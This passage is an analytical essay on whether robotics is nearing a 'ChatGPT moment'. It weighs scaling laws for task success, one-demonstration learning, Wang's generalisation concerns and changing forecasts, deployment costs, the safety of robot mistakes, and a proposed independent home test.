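Scaling curves are a good way to test Hafner's claim. Language model developers found that prediction errors fell along a smooth curve as they added data, parameters and computation, so they could estimate the benefit of a larger model before paying for it. RoboJEPA's prediction errors fell in the same way, but a smaller prediction error doesn't guarantee that a robot completes more tasks.

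*In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics* (Paxton, 2026) reports more direct evidence from Skild AI. The company's S1 model does in-context learning, meaning it watches a demonstration of a new task and then attempts it without further training. Skild AI found that the model's success rate at this follows a scaling law. Paxton also cites similar models from Generalist AI, Rhoda and Ant Group's robotics team, and says the four together show "conclusively" that developers can scale this ability.

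"Conclusively" is too strong for results that mostly come from companies selling the models. But the scaling result is important because it concerns success at tasks, not just prediction. Academic work also supports the idea, with Edward Johns's team teaching a robot a thousand tasks in a day from one demonstration of each. In-context learning emerged in language models without anyone training for it, but Paxton says robot developers often have to train for it deliberately.

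Predictable progress can still be very expensive. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a robot's failure rate falls as

failure rate = k × D^(−β)

where D is the amount of data and k and β are constants. With β = 0.5, halving the failure rate takes four times as much data, so going from 90% success to 99% takes 100 times as much. With β = 0.25, it takes 10,000 times as much. If a robot reached 90% with Generalist AI's 57 years of recordings, it would need 5,700 years in the first case and 570,000 in the second. The value of β could therefore matter more than any of the assumptions in Goldberg's estimate, and it may be different for folding towels and plugging in chargers.

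### Wang's objection about generalisation

On August 20, three days before Mims's column appeared online, Wang said the industry's biggest bottleneck was generalisation. With enough training in one fixed setting, a robot can succeed almost 100% of the time, but the rate drops sharply when the object or surroundings change. Wang expected truly general robots in two to three years if progress was fast and five to ten if it was slow, according to the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily.

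According to the Chinese news site 中华网, Wang explains that a language model's inputs and outputs are digital, so they hardly change on the way in or out. A robot, he says, loses some information each time it senses something and introduces some error each time it moves. It usually gets the general direction right but the fine details wrong. Unitree's own factory robots can do simple assembly work, but they are less efficient than people and need retraining for every new task.

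Learning from one demonstration is the most promising answer to the complaint about retraining, because a worker could show the robot a new job once instead of having it retrained. But a demonstration doesn't fix imprecise movement, and a robot that learned to pack one box may still fail when the next has a slightly different lid.

Wang was speaking the day after Unitree joined the Shanghai stock exchange's technology market, and its shares had risen by 460%, according to *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots may be years from* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). His cautious forecast deserves some extra weight because it did nothing to help the share price.

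By October, Wang had become much more optimistic. TechRadar's *Robots could get a ‘ChatGPT moment’* reports that, because of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Wang now believed a breakthrough could come "within one or two years", perhaps through a GPT-7 released in 2027. This fits badly with Mims's argument that robots need a different kind of model, because a leading robot maker shortened its forecast in response to a general-purpose model.

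Such a model could help in at least two ways. One is to speed up research. According to the Guangzhou newspaper Yangcheng Evening News, Unitree is working on a system in which a large model looks for new papers and open-source projects, writes control code, tests it in simulation and on real robots, and uses the results to improve the code.

The other is to control the robot itself. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes tests in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a two-armed robot using images from its cameras. Astra succeeded 90% of the time on the harder of two object-selection tests, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it instead had to choose from a list of ready-made movements using text descriptions, it succeeded only 25% of the time on the easier test. The setups were fixed, so the experiment provides little evidence about Wang's main problem,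 which is what happens when the setup changes.

In November, Wang still called generalisation the thorniest problem, although he thought a turning point was in sight. These forecasts are unstable. Between August and October, the upper end of the range fell from ten years to two because of a new language model, not a new robot result.

### Delivering robots and living with their mistakes

A new ChatGPT user needed only a browser, but robots have to be built and installed. *The jagged frontier gets a body* (Asséo and Candelon, 2026) reports that China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, or 59% of the world total, which implies about 600,000 worldwide. At that rate, it would take more than 160 years to install 100 million robots, the number of users ChatGPT gained in two months. The comparison is a bit unfair because one hospital robot could serve hundreds of people, but that isn't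 enough to close the gap.

Robots are also unlikely to get cheaper at the rate computers did. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks's argument that engineers can't keep shrinking a machine that has to lift real objects. Today's robots may be about four times as large as they need to be, so Brooks thinks their price might eventually fall by a factor of four. Wang also worries that going from tens of thousands of robots a year to millions would strain manufacturing, reliability and repairs.

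The best reply to this objection is that software such as Skild AI's can spread faster than hardware. The company's co-founder Abhinav Gupta tells Tutova that the ChatGPT moment is real but will arrive one deployment at a time. That is a sensible description of how factories buy equipment, but ChatGPT arrived in almost the opposite way.

The model also costs money to run, about $5 per attempt with Astra in Toropov's tests. At that price, a household that gave its robot 20 small jobs a day would pay $36,500 a year. Smaller models that run on the robot would cost much less, and the price of using large ones may fall quickly.

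A robot's mistakes are also harder to undo than a bad paragraph from ChatGPT, which a person can delete. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, imagine a care-home robot handing "a breakable cup of coffee to a breakable resident". Such a robot needs to be far more reliable than a chatbot before anyone can leave it unsupervised.

Some jobs allow more mistakes. Ambi's figures work out to about 520 packages per hour of robot data, and Goldberg says the machines drop one "a few times an hour". If that means three an hour, they succeed about 99.4% of the time. This is good enough because a dropped parcel usually survives and a person can help. Waymo also has people who can guide a car remotely when its software can't handle a situation.

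Candelon and Asséo therefore expect robots to spread task by task. They estimate that robots will handle objects on assembly lines within three years, restock shelves and serve customers within five, and provide general help at home in 10 to 15. Asséo helps sell Chinese robots in Europe and so has a reason to talk up demand, but still puts home robots at least a decade away. Wang expects robots to reach commercial services before factories or homes.

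### Are today's robots like GPT-2?

The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* compares robots to GPT-2, the language model OpenAI announced in February 2019. It notes that robots still struggle with simple tasks such as untangling cables and chopping vegetables, while roboticists have plenty of money and high morale.

GPT-2 could continue almost any text, often convincingly for a paragraph, before it contradicted itself or went off topic. Few people had a practical use for it. It mattered because one model, trained only to predict text, had learned a little of many different skills, and because larger versions were better. Like GPT-2, current robot models can attempt a wide range of tasks but are unreliable at most of them.

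ChatGPT came three years and nine months after GPT-2, but there is no good reason to expect robotics to follow the same schedule, which would put its breakthrough around 2030. OpenAI could build GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, using text that people had already written, while robot developers have to produce much of their data as they go. Not everyone agrees on the starting point either. Generalist AI's chief executive discussed robotics' "GPT-3 moment" on a podcast hosted by the investor Joe Lonsdale.

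### What would count as the breakthrough?

Wang has proposed the clearest test. A robot should complete about 80% of its tasks from spoken or written instructions in 80% of unfamiliar settings, according to *王兴兴：具身智能ChatGPT时刻最快2到3年，双80%标准如何定义？* (玩机手记, 2026). A robot that just met this standard and failed every task in the other settings would complete about 64% of tasks overall.

π0.7's 60–80% success rate on new tasks may look close to that, but its developers chose the tasks and ran the tests. Wang's standard depends heavily on who picks the tasks, because "put the cup on the table" and "put the duvet in its cover" would each count as one. It would also be a research milestone and not a sign that the robot was ready to sell. A household robot that failed at one job in five would need constant supervision.

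For Paxton, a GPT moment means that someone who isn't a robotics expert can use a robot to solve their own problems by showing it a task once. This is easier to observe than general ability, and it could happen first in a workshop or warehouse, where a patient employee can help when the robot gets stuck.

A convincing test would combine the two. Independent testers could take one robot model to 50 homes that its developers had never seen and let the residents of each home choose 20 jobs. They could allow one demonstration per job, forbid retraining and remote control, and publish every attempt. If the robot completed at least 16 of the 20 jobs in 40 of the homes, it would match Wang's two 80% figures, although Wang's standard is stricter because the robot gets only instructions. The testers should also set a time limit, because a very slow robot isn't much help.
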